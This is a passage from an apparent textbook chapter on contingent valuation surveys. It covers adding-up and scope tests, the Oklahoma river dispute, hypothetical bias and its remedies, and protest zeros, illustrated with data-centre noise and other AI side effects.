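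A fixed threshold also has a practical problem, because whether a survey passes can depend on how the elasticity is calculated. In the Lofoten survey, the largest oil spill would soil 80 times as much coast as the smallest, and people valued preventing it 1.7 times as much. The midpoint formula gives an elasticity of 0.27. An equally respectable formula, which divides the logarithm of 1.7 by the logarithm of 80, gives 0.12. With a threshold of 0.2, the survey would pass only under the midpoint formula.

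### The adding-up test

If theory allows almost any positive elasticity, a survey can hardly fail a test based on elasticity. The *adding-up test* is stricter because it checks an equality that must hold for anyone with consistent preferences, whatever their elasticity. The value of a whole should equal the value of its first part plus the value of the second part to someone who has already paid for and received the first.

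Take the ten polluted lakes from the earlier example and a resident with income *M*. Let *a* be the most this person would pay to clean five of them, and *b* the most the same person would then pay, having already paid *a*, to clean the other five. By definition:

*u*(*M* − *a*, five clean) = *u*(*M*, none clean)

*u*(*M* − *a* − *b*, ten clean) = *u*(*M* − *a*, five clean)

Combining the two equations gives *u*(*M* − *a* − *b*, ten clean) = *u*(*M*, none clean), so *a* + *b* is also the most the person would pay to clean all ten lakes at once. In the earlier example, the first five lakes were worth $40 and the next five $15, which adds up to the $55 for all ten.

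The test works only if the people valuing the second part are told, and believe, that the first part will be provided anyway. Suppose a researcher asks one group about cleaning five lakes and another about cleaning the other five, and tells neither group that the rest will be cleaned. Each group might offer $40. The parts would then add up to $80, compared with $55 for all ten lakes, even though nobody had answered inconsistently.

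The second group should also have already paid for the first five lakes, which is harder to arrange because the researcher doesn't know what each person would have paid. If the survey presents those lakes as a gift, people have slightly more money left than the theory requires. For a household earning $50,000, an extra $40 should make almost no difference. But Whitehead suspects that people answer with a smaller budget in mind, such as what they normally give to environmental causes. If that budget is $100, an extra $40 matters a good deal.

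### The dispute over an Oklahoma river

*They doth protest too much, methinks* (Whitehead, 2024) traces the test to a 1993 book edited by Jerry Hausman and a 1996 paper by Peter Diamond. It is the latest paper in a dispute that began with a 2009 study by David Chapman and colleagues of pollution damage to the Illinois River system and Tenkiller Lake in Oklahoma. Their large survey included an ordinary scope test, in which separate groups valued a larger and a smaller clean-up.

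In 2012, Kristy Mathews, Kenneth Train and William Desvousges, who had led the bird study, reinterpreted this as an adding-up test. This test requires the difference between the two values to equal the value of the part that the smaller clean-up left out, and they argued that the difference was too small. Chapman and colleagues replied that the critics had misread their study, which had never valued that part.

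Desvousges, Mathews and Train then ran the missing test themselves, with funding from BP. They adapted the Oklahoma questionnaire for an online survey in which one group valued the whole clean-up and four other groups each valued one successive part of it. Using the Turnbull lower bound, the cautious estimate from the noise example, they reported in 2015 that the four parts added up to "about three times" the value of the whole. An agency that assessed the clean-up in four stages would therefore count about three times as much benefit as one that assessed it all at once.

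In a 2020 comment, Whitehead argued that the survey had not asked the questions the theory requires, that its data were poor, and that the parts and the whole no longer clearly differed under other standard estimation methods. The reply from Desvousges, Mathews and Train listed twelve mistakes, two of which were plainly statistical errors.

First, Whitehead had treated two values as indistinguishable because their confidence intervals overlapped, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If one estimate is $100 and another is $130, each give or take $20, the intervals overlap, but the margin of error on the difference is only about $28, so the $30 gap is significant.

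Second, he had added up medians. Suppose three people value one part at $0, $0 and $30, and another part at $0, $30 and $0. Both medians are zero, but their values for the two parts together are $0, $30 and $30, so the median for the whole is $30. According to *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), a blog post that quotes the reply, the three critics said that once they corrected the errors, adding-up failed in every theoretically valid model Whitehead had used.

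They also responded to Whitehead's complaint about data quality by examining 15 data sets from his own papers. In 12 of them, the share of people voting yes rose at some point as the price went up. At the highest price, between 14% and 53% of people in his studies still voted yes, compared with 15% to 45% in theirs. They wrote that if his data were no worse than usual, these problems are pervasive in contingent valuation.

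In his 2024 answer, Whitehead calls the overlap mistake "embarrassing" and says he used to teach undergraduates not to make it. He also concedes that his own data have the same kinds of flaws, but argues they are mostly less severe. The online survey had about 33 people per price in each group, below his minimum of 40. His own studies averaged 65 people per price, and the two Oklahoma groups had 182 and 91.

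Whitehead's opponents conceded less than he did. Their own figures confirm that many people in their survey still voted yes at the highest price. They acknowledged that income had a significant effect on the answers once they weighted the sample, but said that allowing for it did not change the result. The effect still weakens their case for ignoring income. Whitehead says he asked twice for the online questionnaire and never received it, so outsiders can't check whether it told people that the earlier parts of the clean-up would happen anyway.

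Whitehead then redid the main comparison. He estimates $434 for the whole, with a 95% interval from $234 to $2,062, and $1,114 for the sum of the parts. Because the sum lies inside the interval, he concludes that the data do not show a failure.

This is a fair reading of the statistics, but it gives the method little support. Even on his figures, the parts come to 2.6 times the whole. The interval is so wide that the test would not have rejected any sum between about half and nearly five times the value of the whole. The original Oklahoma data are far more precise, with a value of $279 for the whole and an interval from $245 to $328, but they can't settle the question because that survey didn't include a value for the remaining part. Either side can claim at most that a small online survey produced a large discrepancy, and that nobody knows how much of it was noise.

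### What happens above the highest price

The two sides used the same votes and got $434 for the whole clean-up with one method and about $190 with another. Much of that gap comes from *fat tails*. A survey has a fat tail when many people, say 20% or more, still vote yes at the highest price. Their votes don't show how much more they would pay.

In the noise example, 5% of households voted yes at $80. If the share had been 20%, the same as at $40, the Turnbull lower bound would rise from $18 to $24. The average depends on how the analyst fills in the rest. Suppose the share of yes votes falls in a straight line from 20% at $80 to zero at some higher price:

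| Price at which nobody votes yes | Average value per household |
|---|---|
| Just above $80 | $29.50 |
| $160 | $37.50 |
| $500 | $71.50 |
| $1,000 | $121.50 |

For a million households, a $50 million noise programme would be worth its cost using the values in the last two rows, but not those in the first two.

Asking about higher prices may not solve the problem. When George Parsons and Kelley Myers did so, people remained insensitive to price in the upper part of the range. Whitehead calls this "a troubling result" and has few objections to the study. If people vote yes without looking at the price, an analyst who takes their votes at face value will mistake inattention for a very high willingness to pay. In one of his own surveys, Whitehead estimated that people had a 36% chance of ignoring the price altogether, and accounting for this halved the estimated value.

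Answers can also be *non-monotone*, meaning that more people vote yes at a higher price than at a lower one. With small groups this can easily happen by chance. For the Turnbull estimate, analysts usually merge the groups. If 20% vote yes at $40 and 25% at $80, and the groups are the same size, they record 22.5% for both. This is reasonable when the reversal is small, but it can hide a survey that has failed completely. In the online river survey, after weighting to match the population, support for the second part of the clean-up rose significantly with its price. Those votes make no sense as a measure of value, but merging the groups still produced a plausible-looking estimate of $112.

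Other methods fit a smooth curve to the votes. In the most common one, the *logit* model, the share voting yes at a price *A* is:

Pr(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*α* + *βA*)))

Here *α* sets the level of support at a price of zero, and *β*, which should be negative, sets how fast support falls as the price rises. One standard estimate of the average value is −*α*/*β*, the price at which half the people vote yes. It doesn't depend on the tail, but it is negative if fitted support is below half at a price of zero. A second estimate, −ln(1 + exp(*α*))/*β*, uses only the part of the curve at prices above zero, so it can't be negative, but it is sensitive to a fat tail.

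The choice between them depends partly on whether people would plausibly hold negative values. Desvousges, Mathews and Train considered it implausible that many people would put a negative value on a cleaner river. Whitehead thinks some might, if they saw the clean-up as a wasteful intrusion into private business. A sound wall could likewise have a negative value for a neighbour who dislikes its look more than the noise.

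### Six estimates from the same votes

*A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these choices matter. It first used a textbook exercise in which the share voting yes falls smoothly from 91% at $5 to 2% at $50. Six estimation methods all gave an average value between $18 and $21. It then applied the same six methods to 120 real data sets from 51 studies published between 1990 and 2022.

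The real votes were much messier. In 22% of comparisons between prices, a larger share of people voted yes at the higher price. Near the top of the price range, an average of 23% still voted yes, so the typical survey had a fat tail. The estimate −*α*/*β* was negative in 18% of the data sets and too imprecise to distinguish from zero in others, which made 28% of these estimates unusable for policy. The second logit formula always gave a positive estimate, but its average was far larger. The exact ratio between the two averages means little because they mix different currencies. Whitehead and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which estimate an agency should use in a cost-benefit analysis.

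The choice of method also affects whether a survey passes its tests. Sixteen of the studies allowed a total of 52 comparisons in which theory predicts which value should be higher, for example because one programme was larger or prevented a greater health risk. At the 90% confidence level, the Turnbull method found a significant difference in the expected direction in 60% of them, and a related method that joins the observed shares with straight lines did so in 73%. The second logit formula did so in 37%, and −*α*/*β*, where it could be used, in 26%.

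The Turnbull method gives small margins of error, partly because merging groups smooths the data, and this makes differences more likely to be significant. That favours the defenders of surveys in a scope test, where a significant difference counts as a pass, but favours the critics in an adding-up test, where it counts as a failure. Whitehead objected to Desvousges, Mathews and Train testing with the Turnbull method alone, and the same objection applies to any scope test that a survey passed only on that method.

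Whitehead and colleagues warn against judging contingent valuation by their results, because better statistical models can detect differences that these simple comparisons miss. They reanalysed 33 comparisons that had shown no significant difference under the second logit formula, this time pooling the two groups in one model, and 15 became significant. Larger samples also help. The average data set had 433 people, but two common ways of calculating the margin of error for the logit estimates agreed only at about 1,100 people for one logit formula and 1,900 for the other.

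Another way to get more information is to ask each person to vote several times. In the North Carolina hemlock survey, estimates based on a single vote failed the scope test, while estimates from a series of votes passed. Whitehead, one of the method's most persistent defenders, has used repeated votes since 2017, after what he calls "a disaster of a survey". He has therefore given up the single yes-or-no question that Johnston and colleagues recommend for public goods. Repeated votes give more precise estimates, but they bring back the risk that people answer strategically or just to be consistent with their earlier votes.

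### Do the prices shown change the answers?

A researcher must choose which prices to show before knowing what people would pay. If people take those prices as a hint about what the programme is worth, the researcher's guess will influence the result. Burrows and colleagues claimed to have found this effect in a survey on endangered species, where people who saw higher prices appeared willing to pay more. Whitehead objects that they used only 4 of the survey's 44 versions, although its designers meant all 44 to be analysed together.

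Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues tested the effect with a randomised experiment in *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions* (2026). In March 2023, they asked 1,299 people in Poland to choose between imaginary drugs that would prevent one, two or four deaths from heart disease per 1,000 people over ten years. One group saw annual costs of 50 to 300 zloty, another 100 to 600, and a third 200 to 1,200.

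The experiment measured the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is the total that many people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 1,000 people would each pay 100 zloty a year for ten years to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 1,000, they would pay a million zloty in all and prevent one expected death, so the VSL is a million zloty. The results, in thousands of zloty, were:

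| Annual costs shown (zloty) | VSL from one extra death prevented per 1,000 | VSL from three extra deaths prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 300 | 1,022 | 762 |
| 100 to 600 | 906 | 763 |
| 200 to 1,200 | 1,130 | 856 |

Making the prices four times as high raised the VSL by only about 12%. The largest gap between any two groups was 25%, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. This is good evidence that people don't simply follow the prices they see, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The estimate of 1,130 has a 95% interval from 666 to 1,719, so a real difference of 25% could easily have gone undetected. Showing people all the prices in advance, or starting with an extreme one, made no significant difference either.

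The size of the risk reduction had a more consistent effect. People offered 2.2 to 2.5 times as much to prevent three times as many deaths, so the VSL was 16% to 25% lower for the larger reduction. For cuts in risk this small, Zawadzki and colleagues expected people to offer about three times as much, which would have made the two VSL columns equal. The difference was not significant at the 5% level in any of the three groups, but it was in the same direction in all of them. An agency that tripled the value of the smaller reduction would overstate what these people offered for the larger one by 19% to 34%.

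## Would people pay what they say they would?

The households in the noise survey vote on a $20 charge without paying it. If half vote yes in the survey but only a third would in a binding vote, the estimate of $18 per household is too high. This gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called *hypothetical bias*. In Chung's rainforest experiment, real donations came to about a fifth of the hypothetical offers.

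### Measuring the gap

In the usual test, researchers offer the same good to two randomly chosen groups and ask both the same question, but only one group actually pays while the other imagines paying. They then divide the average stated value by the average payment. A ratio of 1 means people pay what they say they would, and a ratio of 2 means they state twice what they pay. The economist Peter Bohm published an early comparison in 1972, and later studies have used strawberries, hunting permits, baseball cards and electric juicers.

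In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both hypothetical and real payments. They kept the 28 that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same question format for both, because switching from an open question to an auction could itself change the answers. In *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) relaxed the rule about formats and gathered 87 studies. They also looked separately at comparisons in which researchers had tried to reduce overstatement, for example by warning people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay.

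| Review | Comparisons | Median ratio | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 1.35 | 2.60 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462 | 1.41 | 2.11 |
| – with a remedy | 171 | 1.08 | 1.42 |
| – without a remedy | 291 | 1.58 | 2.52 |

People overstate what they would pay by a mean factor of two or more and a median of about 40%. The mean is higher partly because a few results are extreme. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten largest ratios of stated to actual value average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54. Averaging ratios also pushes the result upwards. If one survey doubles the true value and another halves it, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25 even though the errors are proportionally equal.

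The choice between these corrections could decide whether the noise programme goes ahead. The survey valued the programme at $18 million, and it would cost $12 million. Dividing the value by 1.35 leaves $13.3 million, which still covers the cost, but dividing by 2.60 leaves only $6.9 million. The larger correction would undervalue most of the goods in these studies, while the smaller one would remove little of the error in the one comparison in eight where people overstated what they would pay about tenfold. Murphy and colleagues looked for a pattern in those extreme cases and found none.

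They did find that the ratio rises with the stated value. Their equation predicts a ratio of 1.84 when people state about $7 and 2.59 when they state about $27. Some of this may be an artefact, because a survey in which people happen to overstate what they would pay will produce both a high value and a high ratio.

The reviews disagree about whether hypothetical bias is larger for public or private goods. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), the largest review with 131 studies, found more bias for public goods, while a 2017 review by Foster and Burrows found more for private ones, according to Atozou and colleagues' summary of earlier reviews. Atozou and colleagues themselves found no clear difference, with medians of 1.39 and 1.41. Reductions in AI side effects such as noise or misinformation are public goods, and the reviews give no agreed reason to correct their value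 by more or less than that of a private good such as a juicer.

### When a truthful answer pays

Defenders of surveys object that these averages combine results from very different questions. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, set out the theory behind the objection. A survey question is *consequential* if respondents care about the outcome and believe that their answers might influence it. Economists can then use theory to predict something about how respondents will answer, which they can't do if respondents believe their answers can't change anything.

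Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, give a short proof for a single yes-or-no vote. Take a household with income *M* that faces the $20 charge, and suppose that its yes vote raises the chance of the programme going ahead by *d*. What it can expect to gain by voting yes instead of no is:

*d* × [*u*(*M* − 20, quiet) − *u*(*M*, noisy)]

If *d* is positive, however small, this is a gain for a household that prefers quiet at $20 and a loss for one that doesn't, so each does best by voting truthfully, whatever the others do. If *d* is zero, a household is equally well off with either answer.

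The proof needs four conditions:

- people care about the outcome;
- the authority can make them pay;
- the vote is a yes or no on one project;
- more yes votes never make that project less likely, and at least sometimes make it more likely.

The vote must also have no effect on any other decision. A household that values quiet at $30 might still vote no at $20 if it expects the region to charge the data centre's owner instead.

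Many surveys break these conditions. When payment is voluntary, people can say yes to help a project go ahead without having to pay. Saying yes to a new consumer product may help bring it to the shops, where the respondent can still decide not to buy it. With three options, some people will pick their second choice to keep out the one they like least. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) describes a different problem with open questions. People who want the good may overstate what they would pay if they think the total of all answers decides whether it goes ahead, and understate it if they think their own answer will set their bill.

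The theory identifies the best answer, but it doesn't show that people will make the effort to work it out. If a household would gain $10 and its vote changes the odds of that gain by one in a million, a truthful answer is worth a thousandth of a cent to it.

### A vote on baseball souvenirs

*Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) tested the theory at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. The good was a ticket stub from the game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. Groups of visitors voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a stub. If more than half voted yes, a ten-sided die decided whether the result was binding. The researchers varied the chance of a binding result from group to group and told people in advance what it was. One group knew the vote was purely hypothetical.

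| Chance that a yes majority is binding | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 44.0% |
| 0% | 58 | 60.3% |

Support for the purchase stayed between 41% and 48% whenever people might have to pay, but rose to 60% when they knew they would not.

Two more groups had a reason to vote untruthfully. If the yes side won, everyone would get a stub, and the die roll determined only whether they had to pay for it. The share voting yes was 58% in the group with an 80% chance of having to pay and 71% in the group with a 20% chance. People evidently noticed when a yes vote might get them a stub for free, and someone answering a survey about donations is in roughly the same position.

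The experiment supports the theory, with two reservations. Each group had only about 50 people, so the margin of error on each share is around 14 percentage points and a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Also, the lowest chance above zero was 20%, which voters could see on a die, whereas respondents in an ordinary survey have to guess whether any official will read the results.

Vossler and colleagues ran an experiment that was closer to an ordinary survey. In 2009, they had 220 people in Quebec vote on twelve projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, at costs of C$10 to C$75 each. In the main real-money group, a die picked one of the twelve projects, and the chance of carrying it out equalled the share of yes votes. If it went ahead, everyone paid. Another group voted knowing only that policymakers would see the results. For a typical project, the estimated average value was C$45.05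 with real payments and C$59.63 without, or 32% more.

After the votes, the researchers asked people how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. In the group that didn't pay, 30 of the 55 people expected their choices to have at least a moderate influence. Their values did not differ significantly from those of people who paid.

This is the most encouraging result for surveys, but it rests on 30 people, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. The researchers also didn't assign those beliefs at random, and people who trust the authorities to listen may also answer more carefully. The result doesn't quite match the theory either. Only one person expected no influence at all, so the 24 who expected weak or very weak influence should also have voted truthfully. Vossler and colleagues had not told people how a wider policy would collect the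 money, which may have weakened their incentive to vote truthfully.

An agency could use this finding by counting only respondents who think their answers matter. That would have discarded nearly half of the answers in the Quebec group, and people who distrust the government may also value the good differently.

### Is the real payment the true value?

In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, a follow-up to their earlier paper, Carson and Groves (2011) call tests that use inconsequential questions "completely useless" for judging consequential ones. They also object to Murphy and colleagues' standard of comparison, which assumes that what people actually pay is what the good is worth to them. They argue that this assumption is wrong for donations, because people give less than the good is worth to them when they hope that others will provide it.

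Suppose protecting a forest is worth $20 to someone who says in a survey that they would pay $40 but gives a collector only $5. The survey answer is eight times the donation but only twice what the protection is worth to them. Some of the fivefold gap in Chung's experiment could have arisen this way, but nobody can say how much.

Real payments can also mislead in other ways. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people how much they would accept to give up Facebook for a week. The median was $4.94 when the offer was hypothetical and $15.61 when it was real. But people with the real offer also had to let the researcher check that they had deactivated their accounts. When Lee asked another group to imagine that check, using a survey method designed to reduce bias, the median rose from $11.58 to $15.00. Part of the $15.61 was therefore apparently compensation for being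 monitored.

Carson and Groves prefer other evidence, citing a large 1996 review in which survey values were closely correlated with estimates from people's behaviour and, on average, slightly lower. They also note that polls taken shortly before referendums usually predict the results well. Both points count in favour of surveys, but only for some goods. Estimates from behaviour also contain errors, and they can't be used to check passive-use values. Voters polled a week before a referendum already know the proposal and know that the vote will happen, unlike a survey respondent who first hears about a noise programme from an interviewer.

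### Four remedies

One common remedy, a script known as *cheap talk*, is to tell respondents that people in surveys tend to overstate what they would pay, and to ask them to answer as if they really had to pay. Another is to ask afterward how certain they are and count unsure yes votes as no. A third is to stress that the results will influence policy. A fourth is to pay people a bonus under rules meant to make truthful answers the most profitable.

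The first three remedies appear to work in the reviews. Penn and Hu found that all three significantly reduced the bias. The estimates of Atozou and colleagues imply that a cheap-talk script lowers the ratio by about a quarter and a certainty correction by nearly half, although remedies in general worked less well for public goods. Murphy and colleagues found nine studies that compared results with and without a remedy. The average ratio was 5.42 without one and 1.59 with one. But 5.42 is twice the average for their whole sample, so researchers had mostly tried remedies where the bias was unusually large, and a remedy may reduce it less in a typical survey.

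*Efficacy of hypothetical bias mitigation techniques* (Penn, Hu and Ye, 2024) compared real and hypothetical payments for battery recycling containers in the United States and China. People offered significantly more when the payment was hypothetical. Neither cheap talk nor stressing the consequences reduced this bias in either country. The certainty question could reduce it, but sometimes pushed the corrected values below the real ones, especially in China.

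Overcorrection is hard to avoid because the analyst has to choose a cut-off. Suppose half the households in the noise survey vote yes at $20 and rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Counting only those who answer 8 or more might leave 35% in favour, and counting only the 10s might leave 15%. The survey answers alone don't show which cut-off is right. An analyst who has data on real payments can pick the cut-off that matches them, but the results from the two countries suggest that one borrowed from elsewhere may not fit.

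Carson and Groves have a more basic objection to cheap talk. If a vote already gives people a reason to answer truthfully, a script should not change their answers. When it does lower the values, respondents may be taking it as a hint that the good is disappointing or that other people will avoid paying. People who assume the original values were too high see the drop as a success. Carson and Groves see more merit in a milder script that asks people to consider whether they could afford the payment.

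Truth-rewarding methods try to supply the incentive that ordinary surveys lack. In the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, respondents also guess how others will answer, and an answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people guessed. Lee tested it by asking people whether they would keep $5 they had earned or give it to children with cancer:

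| Group | Chose to donate |
|---|---|
| Real money | 29.7% |
| Hypothetical | 61.3% |
| Hypothetical, with truth serum | 45.3% |
| Hypothetical, with cheap talk | 47.9% |
| Hypothetical, with both | 29.5% |

Each remedy closed about half the gap, and the two together closed all of it. The match is impressive, but it comes from one small donation decision. Lee could tell the remedies had worked only because one group had used real money.

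### Goods that nobody can sell

Zawojska and Krawczyk tried a truth-rewarding method on a programme to put solar panels in Warsaw's stations and parks, a public good they could not provide. They asked people the most they would pay in extra tax each year for five years. The same people had already said how they would split 1,000 złoty (about €220) between themselves and a charity that plants forests, and a few, chosen at random, would have their split carried out.

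In one of the two groups, the researchers added a rule called *choice-matching*. For some winners, they would replace the person's own split of the 1,000 złoty with the average split of people who had stated a similar value for the solar panels. Someone who exaggerated that value would be matched with keen environmentalists and risk giving away more than they wanted to, while understating it would risk giving too little.

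The average stated value was 198 złoty in the ordinary survey and 300 with choice-matching, an increase of about half, whereas most remedies lower the figure. Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that an increase makes sense for an open-ended question, because people may understate their value in the hope of a smaller bill. But the incentive was probably weak. It works only if people expect those who value solar panels highly to give more to the forest, and only about half expected that when the researchers described the two questions to other members of the same survey panel. The actual correlation between the two answers was 0.19 in the choice-matching group, where 1 would be a perfect match.

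Nobody knows what the panels are worth to these people, so nobody can tell whether 198 or 300 is closer to the truth. The same is true of any good that a researcher can neither sell nor put to a binding vote. For some AI side effects, though, a sale or a vote is possible. A region could hold a binding vote on quieter fans in one district, run the survey in a similar district, and use the difference between the results to correct its survey figures elsewhere. A software company could sell an agent that asks before deleting anything and see how many customers pay extra for it.

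But no experimenter can collect $20 from each household and deliver a country with less misinformation or a lower risk of catastrophe. Surveys are also most needed for these harms, because we can infer so little about them from what people buy. To correct such a survey, an analyst has to use a ratio of stated to actual payments measured for goods like ticket stubs and rows of trees. In the studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed, the median stated value was $7.18, and the ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.

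## What does it mean when people refuse to name a price?

Corrections for hypothetical bias require a stated amount, and some people refuse to give one. For example, a resident kept awake by the data centre may refuse because they think its owner should pay for quieter fans. Economists call that answer a *protest zero*, to distinguish it from the *true zero* of a neighbour who sleeps soundly and would gain nothing from the programme.

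### Sorting the zeros

Researchers try to tell the two apart with debriefing questions, usually a list from which people who refuse to pay pick their main reason. For the noise survey, the list and the usual classification might look like this:

| Reason for refusing | Usual classification |
|---|---|
| "The noise doesn't bother me." | True zero |
| "I can't afford it." | True zero |
| "The polluter should pay." | Protest against who pays |
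| "I do not trust the government with the money." | Protest against who collects |
| "This should not be bought." | Protest against putting a price on it |

Being unable to afford the charge counts as a true zero because willingness to pay depends on what a person has.

Researchers often disagree about whether a reason for answering zero counts as a protest or a true zero. Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, reviewed 38 valuation studies and found one that classed "I can't afford this payment" as a protest. A study of folic acid in flour classed people who opposed food additives in principle as true zeros, while a farming study classed people as protesters if they doubted that its proposal would work. In one survey, some people struggled to put a price on pain or on their child's safety, and the researchers classed difficulty in answering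 as a true zero, though other researchers have classed it as a protest.

In a yes-or-no survey, a protest vote looks like any other "no" until someone asks the voter why. In the noise survey, 30% of households voted no at $10. Suppose a third of them, or 10% of all households, would vote no at any price because they think the owner should pay. Leaving out these protest votes would raise the cautious estimate from $18 to $20.

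Most survey researchers ask for reasons only when people refuse to pay, so they miss people who object but offer money anyway. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 meat-eaters in Germany, mostly from a university mailing list, how much more they would pay for eggs and pork if farmers treated the animals better. They asked almost everyone for reasons. Overall, 32.3% gave a protest reason, but only 8.7% gave one and also answered zero to at least one of the four payment questions. One of the reasons on the list was that animal welfare is a moral question that money cannot regulate.

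### How common protest is

Frey and Pirscher put the share of protesters at about 20% across many studies. For the largest count, *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010) gathered 254 samples from 157 studies. Frey and Pirscher report that the average share in that count was 18% and the highest 59%. Meyerhoff and Liebe also found that most studies did not adequately explain how protesters were identified or handled.

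Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2013), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, pooled individual answers from 52,935 people in 38 samples. Protesters made up 11% of the total, a low figure because several very large surveys had hardly any. The average rate across surveys was about 19%, in line with the other estimates. Rates ranged from almost zero to 56%, and protesters often made up more than 60% of the people who refused to pay.

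The type of good had the largest effect. Among choice experiments, the odds of a protest were more than five times as high for goods that people can't buy in a market, enough to raise a protest rate of 4% to about 18%. Asking people to state the most they would pay also produced more protest than a choice experiment, while internet surveys, longer descriptions and familiarity with the good were associated with less. Taxes made no clear difference, but Meyerhoff and Liebe found more protest when the payment was an entrance fee. Since nobody assigned these features at random, some of the differences may come from the topics of the surveys.

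The evidence on who protests is contradictory. Meyerhoff and colleagues found that older people and parents were more likely to protest, and that men and women were equally likely to. In the German survey, the people who answered zero and gave a protest reason were younger, poorer and more often female than the rest. So an analyst can't assume the same kinds of people are missing from every survey.

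### Three ways to count a protester

Suppose a survey asks 100 people what they would pay for quieter fans. Sixty would pay $20 on average, 20 give true zeros and 20 protest. The payers offer $1,200 in total, and the average depends on what the analyst does with the protesters:

| Treatment of the 20 protesters | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | $1,200 ÷ 80 | $15 |
| Count them as zeros | $1,200 ÷ 100 | $12 |
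| Give them the payers' average | ($1,200 + $400) ÷ 100 | $16 |

A programme that costs $14 per person is worth its cost under two of these treatments and not under the third.

Analysts most often drop the protesters, which amounts to assuming that they value quiet at $15 on average, like the other 80 people. If the people who suffer most from the noise are also the angriest about paying, $15 is too low. If many protesters don't care much about the noise and picked an excuse that sounded respectable, $15 is too high. The average also depends on how the analyst classifies disputed answers. Moving ten people who said they couldn't afford to pay from the true zeros to the protesters raises it to $17.

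Counting protesters as zeros contradicts what many of them say, but some economists argue that respondents are judging a whole policy, including who pays, so a refusal is a legitimate verdict on that policy. Using zeros makes sense if the region wants to know whether its charge would win a vote. But it gives the wrong answer when a court or a tax authority wants to know the size of the harm, because a resident loses the same amount of sleep whoever pays for the fans.

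Giving protesters the payers' average assumes that none of them is indifferent. A more careful version predicts each protester's value from their age, income and other characteristics. More complex statistical models also adjust for how likely each kind of person is to protest. These methods work only if the survey recorded whatever makes protesters different from payers.

An older survey suggests that protesters are hard to predict from their personal characteristics. Halstead, Luloff and Stevens, in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, analysed a 1989 mail survey about preserving or managing bald eagles, wild turkeys and coyotes in New England. The bald eagle version asked people to imagine that budget cuts had ended public protection, then asked whether they would give a set sum each year to a private trust fund. Of 305 respondents, 98 protested. About 63% of the protesters wanted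 the money to come from taxes and licence fees, and the other 37% said wildlife mattered to them but refused to put a dollar value on it. A statistical model with 17 characteristics, including income, education and hunting, correctly identified only 28% of the protesters.

Dropping the protesters raised the average offer from $9.80 to $14.46, but in one model of the yes-or-no answers it lowered the average from $20.43 to $15.77, so the direction of the effect depended on the method. In the German survey, dropping protesters under either definition raised the average offers by no more than 8%. Removing unusually high offers had a much larger effect, cutting the average for one of the egg questions by 40%.

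Halstead and colleagues also asked how much people had actually donated to wildlife in the previous year. Protesters had given $11.61 on average and the others $34. If protesters in the invented survey valued quiet a third as much as everyone else, the average would be $13. But most of the New England protesters objected specifically to funding wildlife through donations, so their small donations are weak evidence of how much they cared. Those who had refused to name a dollar value had given $27.58, much closer to what non-protesters gave.

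Halstead and colleagues recommend reporting a range whose low end counts protesters as zeros and whose high end assigns them an average value. In the invented survey, the range would be $12 to $16. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but the true average could be above $16. If the 20 protesters would each pay $100 to be rid of the noise, the average would be $32.

### Refusing to make the trade

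Better survey design can remove some protests. A region could address the objection that "the polluter should pay" by charging the data centre and asking residents about the resulting higher prices. It could address distrust of the government by putting the money in an independent fund. But according to Halstead and colleagues, the philosopher Mark Sagoff interpreted protest zeros as "refusals to sell". If he is right, many protesters understand the question and would reject any version of it.

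Economists describe the most extreme refusals as *lexicographic preferences*, after the way a dictionary considers the second letters of words only when the first letters are the same. Similarly, someone with these preferences about an endangered species looks first at whether it survives and considers money only if the options are equal on that point, so no amount of money could make up for losing the species.

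If we take people who refuse to name a price literally, they would give up everything to save the thing being valued, so recording a zero is the opposite of their position. Even if they feel a duty to save it only after meeting their basic needs, a survey still can't use the resulting numbers. Someone who earns $50,000 and needs $30,000 to live on would offer $20,000, and that one answer would add $200 to the average in a sample of 100.

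Spash and Hanley, in *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, found that a significant share of people refused to trade biodiversity for other goods, and concluded that money bids fail to measure what losing biodiversity means to these people. Hanley, Spash and Walker (1995), in *Problems in valuing the benefits of biodiversity protection*, explained what such refusals mean for cost-benefit analysis. A project passes the usual test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. If even one loser would refuse any sum, the test, strictly applied, would reject every project that harms that person.

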